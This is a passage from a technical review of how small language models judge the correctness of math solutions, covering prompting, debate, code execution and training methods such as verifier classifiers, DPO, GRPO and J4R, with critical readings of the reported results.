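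Igitkhanian and Arakelyan go too far in arguing that a model that can't correct itself after seeing the correct answer won't manage it without seeing the answer. The second attempt included the hint but not the original reasoning. Writing a helpful hint without revealing the answer is also a teaching task, and a model might notice its error but explain it badly. Zhang and colleagues also gave their models more information, a full correct solution rather than just the answer.

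Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. The longer hints often repeated text, continued the question or included parts of the instructions. The pattern also held in a comparison of 100 examples of similar difficulty, so question difficulty may not fully explain it. But a weak model may both ramble and answer poorly, so shortening its hints wouldn't necessarily help.

### Self-critique and the quality of the reasoning

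Self-critique can also affect the reasoning without changing the final answer. Advani, whose audit found flawed reasoning behind many right answers, also asked the three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to criticise their reasoning and correct it if necessary. The scores other language models gave the reasoning fell by 0.14 standard deviations on average and by 0.33 in the worst cases reported. These effects are small: if the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 means that reasoning written with self-critique would score higher than reasoning written without it about 46 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

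Advani's explanation is "pseudo-reflection", meaning that a small model asked to reflect writes text that resembles reflection without checking anything. As evidence, Advani reports that self-critique changed the kinds of error in the flawed steps. The share of calculation errors fell by 4.2 percentage points, while the shares of fabricated information and invalid inferences rose by 2.0 and 2.4 points.

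These are shares of the flawed steps, so when one kind of flaw becomes less common, the others make up more of the total. The models may therefore have fabricated no more often than before. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance if Advani divided the 1,000 classified steps evenly among the four conditions. Pseudo-reflection would fit the superficial approvals that small judges often write, but comparing a model's critiques of sound and flawed reasoning would be a more direct test. If it criticises the solution that ends on 56 as much as the one that ends on 280, it can't use its critiques to decide which one to rewrite.

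## Remedies without training, from prompts and tools to panels of judges

A small model can give better verdicts without being retrained. A user can show the judge the correct answer, let it reason for longer, change its instructions, give it a calculator, hide part of the solution or add more judges. Which of these helps depends on why the judge fails.

### Showing the judge the correct answer

Showing a judge the correct answer should help when the judge can't solve the problem itself, because it then only has to compare the solver's answer with the correct one.

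Laddha and colleagues ran the largest test of small judges under this condition, with 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two other models, one strong and one weaker, answered questions from eight datasets covering mathematics, school science and what the paper calls general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the solver's reasoning and the correct answer, plus a worked solution for mathematics questions. Each gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did best, with 89.55 percent of its verdicts correct when its response was limited to ten tokens. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) reached 88.22 percent. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43.15 percent with ten tokens and 65.53 percent with up to 8,192.

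These results come from judges that were given the correct answer, so they don't show that small models can check answers without it. With the correct answer, Phi-4's quick verdicts on MATH were right 92 percent of the time. When Bi and colleagues had Phi-4 judge MATH answers without it, the verdicts were right 67 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the subject, and the model caught only 34 to 43 percent of the wrong answers. The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of providing the correct answer, because the two studies used different solvers and different shares of wrong answers. Laddha and colleagues also conclude that reliable evaluation doesn't require large proprietary models, but they didn't include such models in their comparison.

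Overall accuracy can mislead here too. The two solvers got 89 percent of the GSM8K questions right on average, so a judge that approved every answer would score 89.0 percent. Qwen3-0.6B scored 89.2 percent with ten tokens. Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite of an acceptance bias. It scored only 31.5 percent, which means it accepted at most about 35 percent of the right answers, even though it was shown the correct answer.

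The good judges did worst on HellaSwag, where the solver picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense the task demands, but a judge that is given the correct option shouldn't need much. With long reasoning, six judges from two families all scored between 79.2 and 79.7 percent. Scores this similar suggest a fault in the labels. The labelling program marks an answer wrong if it can't extract a final choice, so a judge that reads the answer properly and accepts it would be counted as mistaken. However, Laddha and colleagues acknowledge mislabelling for only a small fraction of problems, and the judges might also share a real weakness.

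In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how the quality of the reference answer affects judging. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, also served as judges. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

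| Reference in the prompt | All questions | Questions the judge could answer | Questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A correct reference answer helped most on questions the judge couldn't answer, as expected if the reference makes up for missing ability. With a human-written reference, Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one. A wrong reference was worse than none on questions the judge could have answered by itself.

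A popular prompt tells the judge to solve the problem first and then compare the answers with its own solution, which may be wrong. When GPT-4o used its own solution to choose between a right and a wrong answer, its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others. References from a stronger model also need checking. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 solutions supplied with an existing benchmark.

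Good references take a long time to produce. Each finance question and its solution took about an hour to write, clean and verify. That is practical for a benchmark that many people will reuse, but a person with a new question would have to work out the answer that the judge was supposed to check.

### Letting the judge reason for longer

A judge that has to answer in ten tokens has no room to redo a calculation or go back over the question in writing. Allowing more tokens should therefore help a judge that has the ability to do so. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, whether it helped depended on the subject and the judge. The table shows averages over the three mathematics datasets and over the three general ones, calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

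| Judge | Mathematics, 10 tokens | Mathematics, 8,192 tokens | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | 86.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 67.0% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5% | 86.0% | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
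| Phi-4 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

Of the 13 judges that ran in both settings, eight did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general questions with long reasoning. Among the better judges, Qwen3-4B had the biggest gain on a single dataset, rising from 71.4 to 94.6 percent on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks rather than the judges' ability. On mathematics, though, the split closely follows size. Long reasoning helped all four judges under 2 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3.2-3B, and hurt the other eight, which have 3 to 14 billion. Apparently the weakest judges needed long reasoning even to compare two answers, while the stronger ones could already do that and the extra text only gave them more chances to make mistakes.

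A judge can go wrong by following the solver's reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0 to 85.5 percent on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, and most of its new mistakes were on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The paper calls this "reasoning sycophancy", but the plausible steps may have distracted the judge from the comparison.

The settings also differed in more than length. The quick prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, which is how the labels define correctness. A judge that reasons through the steps might reject a right answer because of a faulty step and be marked wrong for it. For the Qwen3 models, the long setting also switched on a separate thinking mode.

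Quick verdicts are much cheaper, though perhaps not by the factor of nearly 800 that Laddha and colleagues give. That figure compares only the maximum number of tokens each judge can write, but both must also read the same prompt. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and writing a token costs four times as much as reading one. Including the prompt, a ten-token verdict then costs about a sixtieth as much as a response of 8,192 tokens, and about an eighth as much as one of 1,000.

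Reasoning seems more useful for ratings. When the same 16 judges rated 80 conversations from 1 to 5, Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the ratings of two much larger models. Ordinary Phi-4, the best judge of right and wrong, had only 0.21. But on summaries, ordinary Phi-4 had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.52. A high correlation on the conversations may therefore mean that a judge shares the larger models' preferences, which isn't quite the same as judging well.

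### Telling the judge to be strict

An instruction to be strict might raise the threshold of a judge that accepts too many answers, but like Kim's separate checking role, it gives the judge no new information.

Laddha and colleagues gave five judges a strict role, a lenient role and four others, and tested each role with both quick verdicts and long reasoning. The strict role raised accuracy in only three of the ten cases, by 1.5 points at most. With long reasoning, it lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points because the model rejected more right answers. The lenient role told judges to give partial credit and overlook minor errors. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points on quick verdicts, because the model accepted wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changed with any role.

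Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts improved under both the strict role (by 1.5 points) and the lenient one (by 2.2). This is hard to explain if the roles only moved its threshold, and suggests that almost any added instruction changed how it handled the task. All of these judges also had the correct answer, which probably made them harder to sway than a judge that has to decide for itself whether 280 is right.

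Bi and colleagues tried something similar without supplying the correct answer. One of their prompts described the judge as a "robust reasoner" that meticulously verifies every step. On olympiad-level algebra, it raised Gemma3-12B's error detection rate from 66 to 79 percent. Gemma's true acceptance rate also rose, from 61 to 65 percent, so the model wasn't just rejecting more answers, although the set had only 45 right answers and the rise amounts to about two of them. Under the same prompt, Qwen3-4B's error detection rate fell from 62 to 49 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 25 to 23 percent. The changes in error detection for Gemma and Qwen were more substantial, and they went in opposite directions even though the two models had started at nearly the same rate.

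A prompt that worked for one small judge may not work for another, so it needs testing with the new judge on both right and wrong answers.

### Working backwards from the answer

Another kind of prompt changes the problem that the judge has to solve. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model test its answers by predicting a missing part of the question:

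1. The model writes several solutions to the question.
2. It turns each answer into a statement, such as "56 rolls are left."
3. The researchers add the statement to the question and replace one of the numbers with X.
4. The model works out X, several times for each hidden number.
5. The answer that most often leads back to the original numbers wins.

For the baker's rolls, the new problem might be to find X if a baker makes X rolls a day for 7 days, sells five sixths of them and has 56 left. X is then 48, which matches the original question. If 280 rolls are left, X is 240, and if 66 are left, X is about 56.6, so neither matches. The method can therefore catch both the slip and the misreading without the judge having to assess whether the working looks right.

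A model that checks an answer by hiding a number in the question and solving for it can still repeat the original misreading. If it treats 280 as the number sold, it will calculate that five sixths of 7X is 280, find that X is 48, which matches the hidden number, and confirm the wrong answer. Some numbers also can't be recovered from the answer. If a question gives a worker's hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday but asks only about weekend pay, the answer doesn't depend on Friday's hours. Weng and colleagues therefore hide each number in turn. Checking five candidate answers to a question with three numbers, and repeating each check ten times, would take 150 extra solutions.

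The method raised the GSM8K accuracy of one 175-billion-parameter model from 60.8 to 65.1 percent. An earlier, much weaker model of the same size went from 13.8 to 13.9 percent and gained less than one point on seven of the eight datasets. The weaker model probably gained little because solving for X is often at least as hard as solving the original problem. A small model that rarely solves the original problem can't be expected to do much better at solving for X.

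A simpler method did better: the stronger model wrote many solutions, and the researchers took the most common answer, which gave 78.0 percent accuracy. Adding the backward check raised that to 78.3 percent. These models date from the early days of step-by-step prompting, and the backward check is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still useful to test whether any new checking procedure improves on taking the most common answer.

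### Voting and debate

A panel can correct one judge's mistake if the other judges don't make it too. If three judges were each correct 89.5 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be correct about 97 percent of the time. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61 percent, compared with 89.55 percent for Phi-4 alone, and needed three times as many verdicts. The judges evidently made nearly all the same mistakes. If some of these apparent mistakes are really faulty labels, no panel could have corrected them.

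In a debate, the judges also read each other's arguments and may change their verdicts. Two studies of debate seem to contradict each other. Bi and colleagues found that it let some small judges match or beat larger ones, while Laddha and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in every configuration.

Bi and colleagues ran copies of one model under different prompts, each describing a style of reasoning. The copies judged an answer separately, then criticised each other's evaluations. Each copy made a final decision, and the majority decision became the panel's verdict. The table shows overall accuracy on roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers from three MATH subjects.

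| Judge | Algebra, alone | Algebra, panel | Number theory, alone | Number theory, panel | Counting and probability, alone | Counting and probability, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 76.3% | 73.8% | 90.0% | 74.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 76.3% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% | 77.9% | 69.2% | 93.9% | 71.1% | 90.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.3% | 64.2% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
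| Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.0% | 79.2% | 72.3% | 76.1% | 71.7% |
| Phi-4 | 67.4% | 64.2% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| *Qwen3-30B-A3B* | 77.9% | | 90.8% | | 88.9% | |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, in the last row, was the best large judge working alone. The Qwen3-14B panel averaged about 1.6 points higher, but that is a difference of seven answers out of nearly 500, so it is safer to say the panel matched it. Every Qwen3 panel scored at least 10 points higher than its model alone. The other three models lost accuracy in six of nine comparisons.

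The prompts by themselves don't explain the Qwen3 gains. When Qwen3-8B judged alone, each of the three reasoning styles lowered its rating, which Bi and colleagues calculated from contests between judges, yet its panel gained 19 to 27 points. Combining several attempts could account for much of that gain. The right comparison would be a majority vote on the copies' first verdicts, which takes less computation than a debate and would separate the effect of having three attempts from the effect of discussing them.

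Laddha and colleagues used a similar procedure. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. The debate stopped once all three agreed, and if they never did, the majority decided. Two panels combined different models, and five each used a single model at three temperatures. All seven did worse than their strongest member alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. The largest loss came when Qwen3-4B debated two weaker models. When copies of Qwen3-4B debated each other and disagreed at first, one that had been correct changed to the wrong verdict in 35 to 40 percent of cases.

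Differences between the models can't fully explain why the two studies conflict, because Qwen3-4B debated with copies of itself in both. It gained 10 to 16 points in one and lost 0.8 points in the other.

The most important difference is probably that Laddha's judges were given the correct answer. Without it, one copy of Qwen3-4B may find an error that the others missed, and the others can then check the argument. If every copy is shown that the answer should be 56, there is little left to find, and a wrong argument can only make their judgments worse.

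The gain in accuracy also depends on what share of the answers are right. On algebra, the Qwen3-14B panel's error detection rate rose from 34 to 59 percent, while its true acceptance rate fell by 2 or 3 points. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this raised accuracy by 11 points. If 89 percent of the answers had been right, as with the GSM8K answers that Laddha's judges were shown, the same changes would have raised accuracy by less than one point, and a slightly larger fall in the true acceptance rate would have lowered it.

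The debates also differed in their instructions. Bi and colleagues told the copies to change their evaluation if they had found a mistake in it, and to use the others' evaluations only for reference. This may have made correct judges less likely to be swayed by the others, but that is a guess, because neither study tested the effect of the instruction on its own.

On this evidence, debate is worth trying when a single judge misses many errors, there is no reference answer, and tests have shown that debate helps the model. It has helped Qwen3 models, at least on mathematics. A panel of weak judges will not correct a mistake they all share.

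### Running code

If a program reads each equation in a solution and recomputes it, the judge no longer has to rely on its own arithmetic, which removes that source of error almost completely. This could help with both the missed and the falsely reported calculation errors that Fronsdal found.

But a program only checks what somebody gives it to check. In the table, the first program recomputes the lines of the baker's solution. The other two solve the problem from scratch, one with the question read correctly and one with "left" misread as "sold".

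| Solution | Recomputing each line | New program, question read correctly | New program, question misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 − 280 = 66 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Stops at 280 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Takes 5/6 of 48, ends on 296 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Jumps from 336 to 56 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Recomputing catches only the arithmetic slip, since all the other equations are true. A new program can also catch the misreading, but the judge has to write that program based on its own reading of the question. If the judge misreads "left", the program will return 280 without any arithmetic error. The judge will then reject the right answer, and the computed result will make the mistake look more trustworthy.

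Weng and colleagues also report results for PAL, a method in which the model writes its solution as a program for a computer to run. Without the backward check, PAL raised GSM8K accuracy from 60.8 to 72.0 percent for the stronger model and from 13.8 to 31.8 percent for the weaker one. Running code helped the weaker model far more than the backward check did. These figures come from old 175-billion-parameter models solving problems. A judge that checks answers by solving the problem itself should benefit in the same way if it can write a working program, which the smallest models may not do reliably.

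Code can also replace the judge if the correct answer is available and the solver writes its own answer in a predictable form. Laddha and colleagues checked their judges' verdicts with a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one, using algebra software where two expressions might be equivalent. A small judge becomes useful when the wording varies too much for such a program to find the answer.

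### Changing the judge or hiding the reasoning

When a model repeats its own misreading while checking an answer, the answer needs a judge that makes different mistakes. A judge from a different model family is an attractive option, since Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most in that case.

The main drawback is that a second model roughly doubles the memory needed, unless the computer loads the two models in turn, which is slower. The new judge also has to be good enough at catching errors. In tests by Bi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B caught 5 percent of the wrong algebra answers and Qwen3-4B caught 28 percent. Those answers came from OpenAI models, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse Qwen3-4B might be at judging its own answers. Still, replacing it with Llama-3.1-8B just to get a judge from a different family could easily make the judging worse.

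Models from different families can also make the same mistakes, as the panels that combined Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B show, so it makes sense to test each candidate judge on some of the solver's right and wrong answers before using it.

Hiding the solver's reasoning stops a coherent but wrong argument from persuading the judge, as it did with most of the weaker judges that Tu and colleagues tested. The change is free and shortens the prompt. A judge that sees only the baker's question and the answer 280 has to interpret the question independently, because it can't copy the solver's interpretation that the task is to find five sixths of 336.

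A judge that sees only the final answer also has to solve the problem itself. If it can't, it has no reasoning to check, where a line such as 336 − 280 = 66 might have exposed the error. It may then reject right answers because it can't confirm them, as Qwen3-8B seems to have done on GSM8K. It will also accept a correct answer of 56 even if the solver's reasoning was wrong, and hiding the reasoning is impossible when the answer is a proof.

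As a compromise, the judge can commit to its own answer before it sees the solver's working, then look for the first step where the two differ. This prevents the solver's misreading from influencing the judge's first attempt, while still letting the judge use the working to find a slip. It takes two passes instead of one. The judge's own answer is still unverified, though, and GPT-4o's agreement was 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer, so a mismatch should be treated as a reason to check again or ask a person, not as proof that the solver is wrong.

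## Training small models to check answers

Training can change a model's ability to check answers, while prompting can only use the ability it already has. The training usually uses thousands of answers whose correctness is known. Researchers may train a classifier to score answers, train a judge to imitate good written judgments, or let a judge write its own judgments and reward it for correct verdicts.

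### Classifiers that score an answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and a classifier to go with them:

1. They briefly trained a solver on the GSM8K training problems.
2. The solver wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and each solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.
3. They trained a separate model, the classifier, to predict these labels.
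4. For each new problem, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the classifier picked the one with the highest score.

The classifier gives a score after every token of the solution, not just at the end. Its training minimises

loss = average of (score − label)² + average of −log(probability of each token)

where the label is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is ordinary language-model training, and including it made the classifier better at judging.

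The classifier can lower its squared error by using any cue that predicts the label. Suppose it can't tell the solutions in some group apart, and a share *p* of them are correct. If it gives them all the score *v*, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *v*)² + (1 − *p*)*v*², which is lowest when *v* = *p*. The classifier therefore learns how often solutions that look like this one end on the right answer. Redoing 336 − 280 would lower the loss, but so would giving shorter solutions lower scores, if wrong solutions tend to be shorter.

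The labels also contain mistakes. A solution to the baker's problem whose errors cancel out still ends on 56, so it is labelled correct despite its false lines. The harm may be limited, because false lines usually lead to wrong answers and so appear mostly in solutions labelled wrong. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, a 175-billion-parameter classifier gave a low score to a solution that had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Labelling by final answer also gives the classifier some practice with misread questions, because the solution ending on 280 counts as wrong even though every line in it is true.

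Memorising answers is another shortcut. All the correct solutions to a training problem share one answer, so a classifier can learn that 56 is the answer to the problem about the baker without learning anything about reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues think this is why the classifier didn't help when they had few training problems.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver paired with a classifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver that answered once. Accuracy rose as the solver wrote more candidates, up to 400 per problem, and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the classifier rates highly. Small classifiers also worked surprisingly well with much larger solvers, which made Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the classifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly.

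In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) made the method work with far smaller models. They trained solvers on 12.3 million problems that GPT-3.5 had written with Python solutions, and trained classifiers on the original GSM8K training problems to pick among the solvers' answers. A 1.3-billion-parameter solver got 68.2 percent of the GSM8K test problems right by itself. When a classifier of the same size picked from 48 candidates, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent, higher than GPT-3.5's 77.4 percent. With solvers and classifiers of 125 and 350 million parameters, the gains were only 5 to 6 points.

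These classifiers had an easier task than most small judges. A computer ran the Python code, so they didn't have to catch arithmetic errors. They also only had to rank the candidates, whereas the judges that Zhang and colleagues trained, which barely helped with self-correction, had to decide which answers to send for rewriting.

Liu and colleagues suggest that enlarging the classifier may help more than enlarging the solver. Increasing the classifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 7.2 points, while the same increase in the solver added 5.1. But the solver's gain was measured without a classifier, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. The smallest solver was also strong already, after training on so many problems, which left less to gain from a larger one.

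### Judges that write before they decide

A classifier has no room to work anything out in writing. A judge that writes a critique before its verdict does, and the simplest way to train one is imitation. A stronger model writes judgments, and training makes the small judge more likely to write the same text by minimising

loss = −sum of log(probability of each token in the stronger model's judgment)

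The training loss counts every token equally, but the verdict is only a small part of the text. A judge can lower its loss a good deal by learning how critiques usually sound. It may learn to write "the steps are clear and the arithmetic is right" well before it learns to tell when that is true.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses pairs of judgments, one better than the other. Let *g* be the log of how many times more likely the better judgment has become since training began, and *b* the same for the worse one. The loss is

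−log σ(β × (*g* − *b*))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the difference counts. DPO penalises the worse judgment as well as encouraging the better one, but if the better judgments also tend to be longer or more confident, the judge can learn that instead.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to write model judgments. The judge writes several of its own on the same answer, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common method, GRPO, then calculates

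advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much each update can change the model. Suppose a judge assesses the wrong answer of 280 rolls eight times and rejects it twice, earning a reward of 1 for each rejection and 0 for each approval. The average reward is 0.25, so the two rejections get an advantage of about 1.7 and the six approvals about −0.6. If the judge approves 280 all eight times, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that answer. A judge with a strong acceptance bias can therefore produce too few rejections for training to correct the bias.

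The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge that correctly rejects the answer 280 gets full marks even if its reason is the false claim that "48 × 7 isn't 336". Training will reward bad reasoning more often in judging than in solving, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes/no verdict but hardly ever on a numerical answer.

### Learning to self-verify

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to judge their own answers to mathematics problems. Each training step went as follows:

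1. The model wrote several answers to each of a batch of problems, and a program checked them against the answer key.
2. The researchers discarded malformed or very long answers, and all problems for which every answer was wrong.
3. They drew answers from many different problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
4. The model judged these answers, and earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's.

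Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers keeps a judge from earning most of the reward by approving everything. But the judge could still do better than chance by rejecting answers to problems that look hard, because wrong answers come mostly from hard problems and right ones from easy problems. Discarding problems with no right answers also removes practice on the problems the model can't solve, where judges tend to need the most help.

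Chen and colleagues tracked how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own answers during training. Its judgments improved when they trained it to judge answers but not when they trained it to solve problems. They also had all three models judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
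|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The skill evidently carries over to answers the judge didn't write, though this solver is itself built on a Qwen model.

Chen and colleagues report that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. The table supports the second claim only for the two smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model's judging improved by 4.4 points after training to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained after training to judge.

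For the second half, they compared how well the models solved six sets of competition and other mathematics problems after each kind of training.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
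| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training to judge did about as well as training to solve, and the resulting answers were much shorter. This comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. A separate test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model includes the untrained version and scores the most common of many answers to each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 52.2 percent before training, 54.2 after training to solve and 55.2 after training to judge. Training to solve added only 2 points in this test, so training to judge may have matched it in the first comparison without improving the models much.

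Chen and colleagues think practice at judging helps a model solve problems because the model learns to notice when its own reasoning has gone wrong. They tested this by giving models the beginnings of solutions with planted mistakes, and the models trained to judge recovered more often than those trained to solve.

A simpler explanation may be that training to judge also trains the model to solve. In the paper's formal description of the training, the judge receives the problem and the answer but not the reasoning that led to it. A judge that sees only "280" has to solve the baker's problem to know whether to reject that answer. Practice at solving never requires the model to call an answer wrong. Showing the judge the full reasoning during training would test this explanation. If solving then stopped improving, the benefit probably came from having to work out the answer.

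Chen and colleagues also alternated between the two kinds of training. Average solving accuracy reached 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent for the three model sizes. This was slightly higher than with either kind alone, except for the 3-billion-parameter model, where training only to judge did as well.

### J4R and the order of answers

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained 7-billion-parameter judges to choose the better of two answers. Such judges often change their choice when the answers swap places. The training data had about 10,000 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer according to the final result. For each pair, the judge wrote 16 judgments with the answers in one order and 16 in the other. A correct choice earned 1 point, and the judgment's format added or subtracted half a point.

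The method changes how GRPO calculates the advantage. The judge makes 16 judgments with the two answers in one order and 16 with them swapped. The method compares each judgment with the other 15 in the same order and also with all 32, then adds the two results. A judge that always picks the first answer is right all 16 times in one order and wrong all 16 times in the other. Ordinary GRPO would compare judgments only within each order, where there is no variation, so the judge would learn nothing. Across all 32 judgments, the right choices get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so the judge can learn to stop choosing by position.

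The researchers trained an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, in several ways and tested the results on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers. They counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders. The last column below is calculated from the other two, using the fact that a judge whose choice changes with the order gives one right verdict and one wrong one.

| Training | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders | Right per single verdict |
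|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Imitation of Llama-3.1-70B | 42.9% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 68.3% | 62.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| J4R | 56.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% |

Imitation and DPO made the judge worse on this test. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's judgments were too unlike the judge's own writing, and that the larger model's ability limited what the judge could learn.

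J4R's gain of nearly 8 points comes almost entirely from the judge becoming much more consistent. Training made it only slightly better at recognising the right answer. A single verdict was right 64.7 percent of the time before training and 66.3 percent after, a difference of about 11 verdicts out of 700. On a second benchmark of 1,483 pairs, the same calculation gives 53.4 percent before and 54.8 percent after.

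Stability is still useful. Someone who shows a judge each JudgeBench pair in both orders and keeps only the choices that agree would get a choice on 69 percent of the pairs before training and 81 percent after. About 70 percent of those choices would be right both before and after training.

J4R did better than GPT-4o, which was right in both orders on 50.3 percent of the pairs, but far worse than OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was right on 83.7 percent. Training on reasoning lowered accuracy on a test of helpful and harmless replies from 83.3 to 77.8 percent.

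The order of answers doesn't matter when a judge sees only one, but Xu and colleagues designed the method for any change to a prompt that shouldn't affect the substance of the verdict. In principle, it could train a judge to give consistent verdicts when asked "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?"

### Better discrimination or better-placed scores?

A judge can score higher after training without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Fronsdal found that Llama 2 7B's confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. If 40 percent of the answers are right, such a judge can become perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 0.4.

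*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) argues that language models can largely evaluate their own answers before they are trained to do so, and that the training only brings this ability out. Its method alternates between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning improves the model's answers using scores from an outside judge. In the second, the model learns to predict those scores, and only the self-evaluation part of its output is trained. About 160 different examples were enough for a noticeable improvement.

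The argument is plausible because so few examples seem unlikely to teach a model much about checking. But the model may mainly have learned which scores the outside judge tends to give. It would also learn the judge's mistakes, since it is trained to match those scores.

The results from Chen and colleagues are ambiguous for a different reason. Their table gives only overall accuracy, not separate rates for right and wrong answers. If 62 percent of the solutions were right, approving all of them would score as well as the trained 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Before training, that model scored 45.6 percent, which is low for a yes/no task, so it may have rejected many right answers or failed to give a usable verdict. Training could fix either problem without making the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

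Their experiment with many answers to the same problem provides better evidence. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged each of its own answers, and the researchers combined those verdicts with the vote for the most common answer. Before the model was trained to judge, adding its verdicts barely changed accuracy on three sets of problems and lowered it by 3.6 points on the fourth. After training, the verdicts raised accuracy on three of the four sets and left the other unchanged. A model that had only become more lenient probably wouldn't help choose among answers in this way.

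But the gains were only 1.2 points on MATH500 (six problems) and 3.4 points on the 2025 AIME competition (two problems right instead of one). The training probably improved discrimination somewhat, but much less than the jump from 45.6 to 62.3 percent might suggest.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

All the judges above learned from an answer key or a stronger model. *Self-Verified Distillation* uses neither. The model writes up to eight solutions to each question and trains on those that pass three kinds of check:

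- The model reads only the solution, guesses what question it answers, and compares that guess with the real question.
- The model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic.
- The model works out its own solution and decides whether the one it is judging is complete and correct.

In the strictest setting, the model repeats each check five times, and one rejection is enough to discard the solution.

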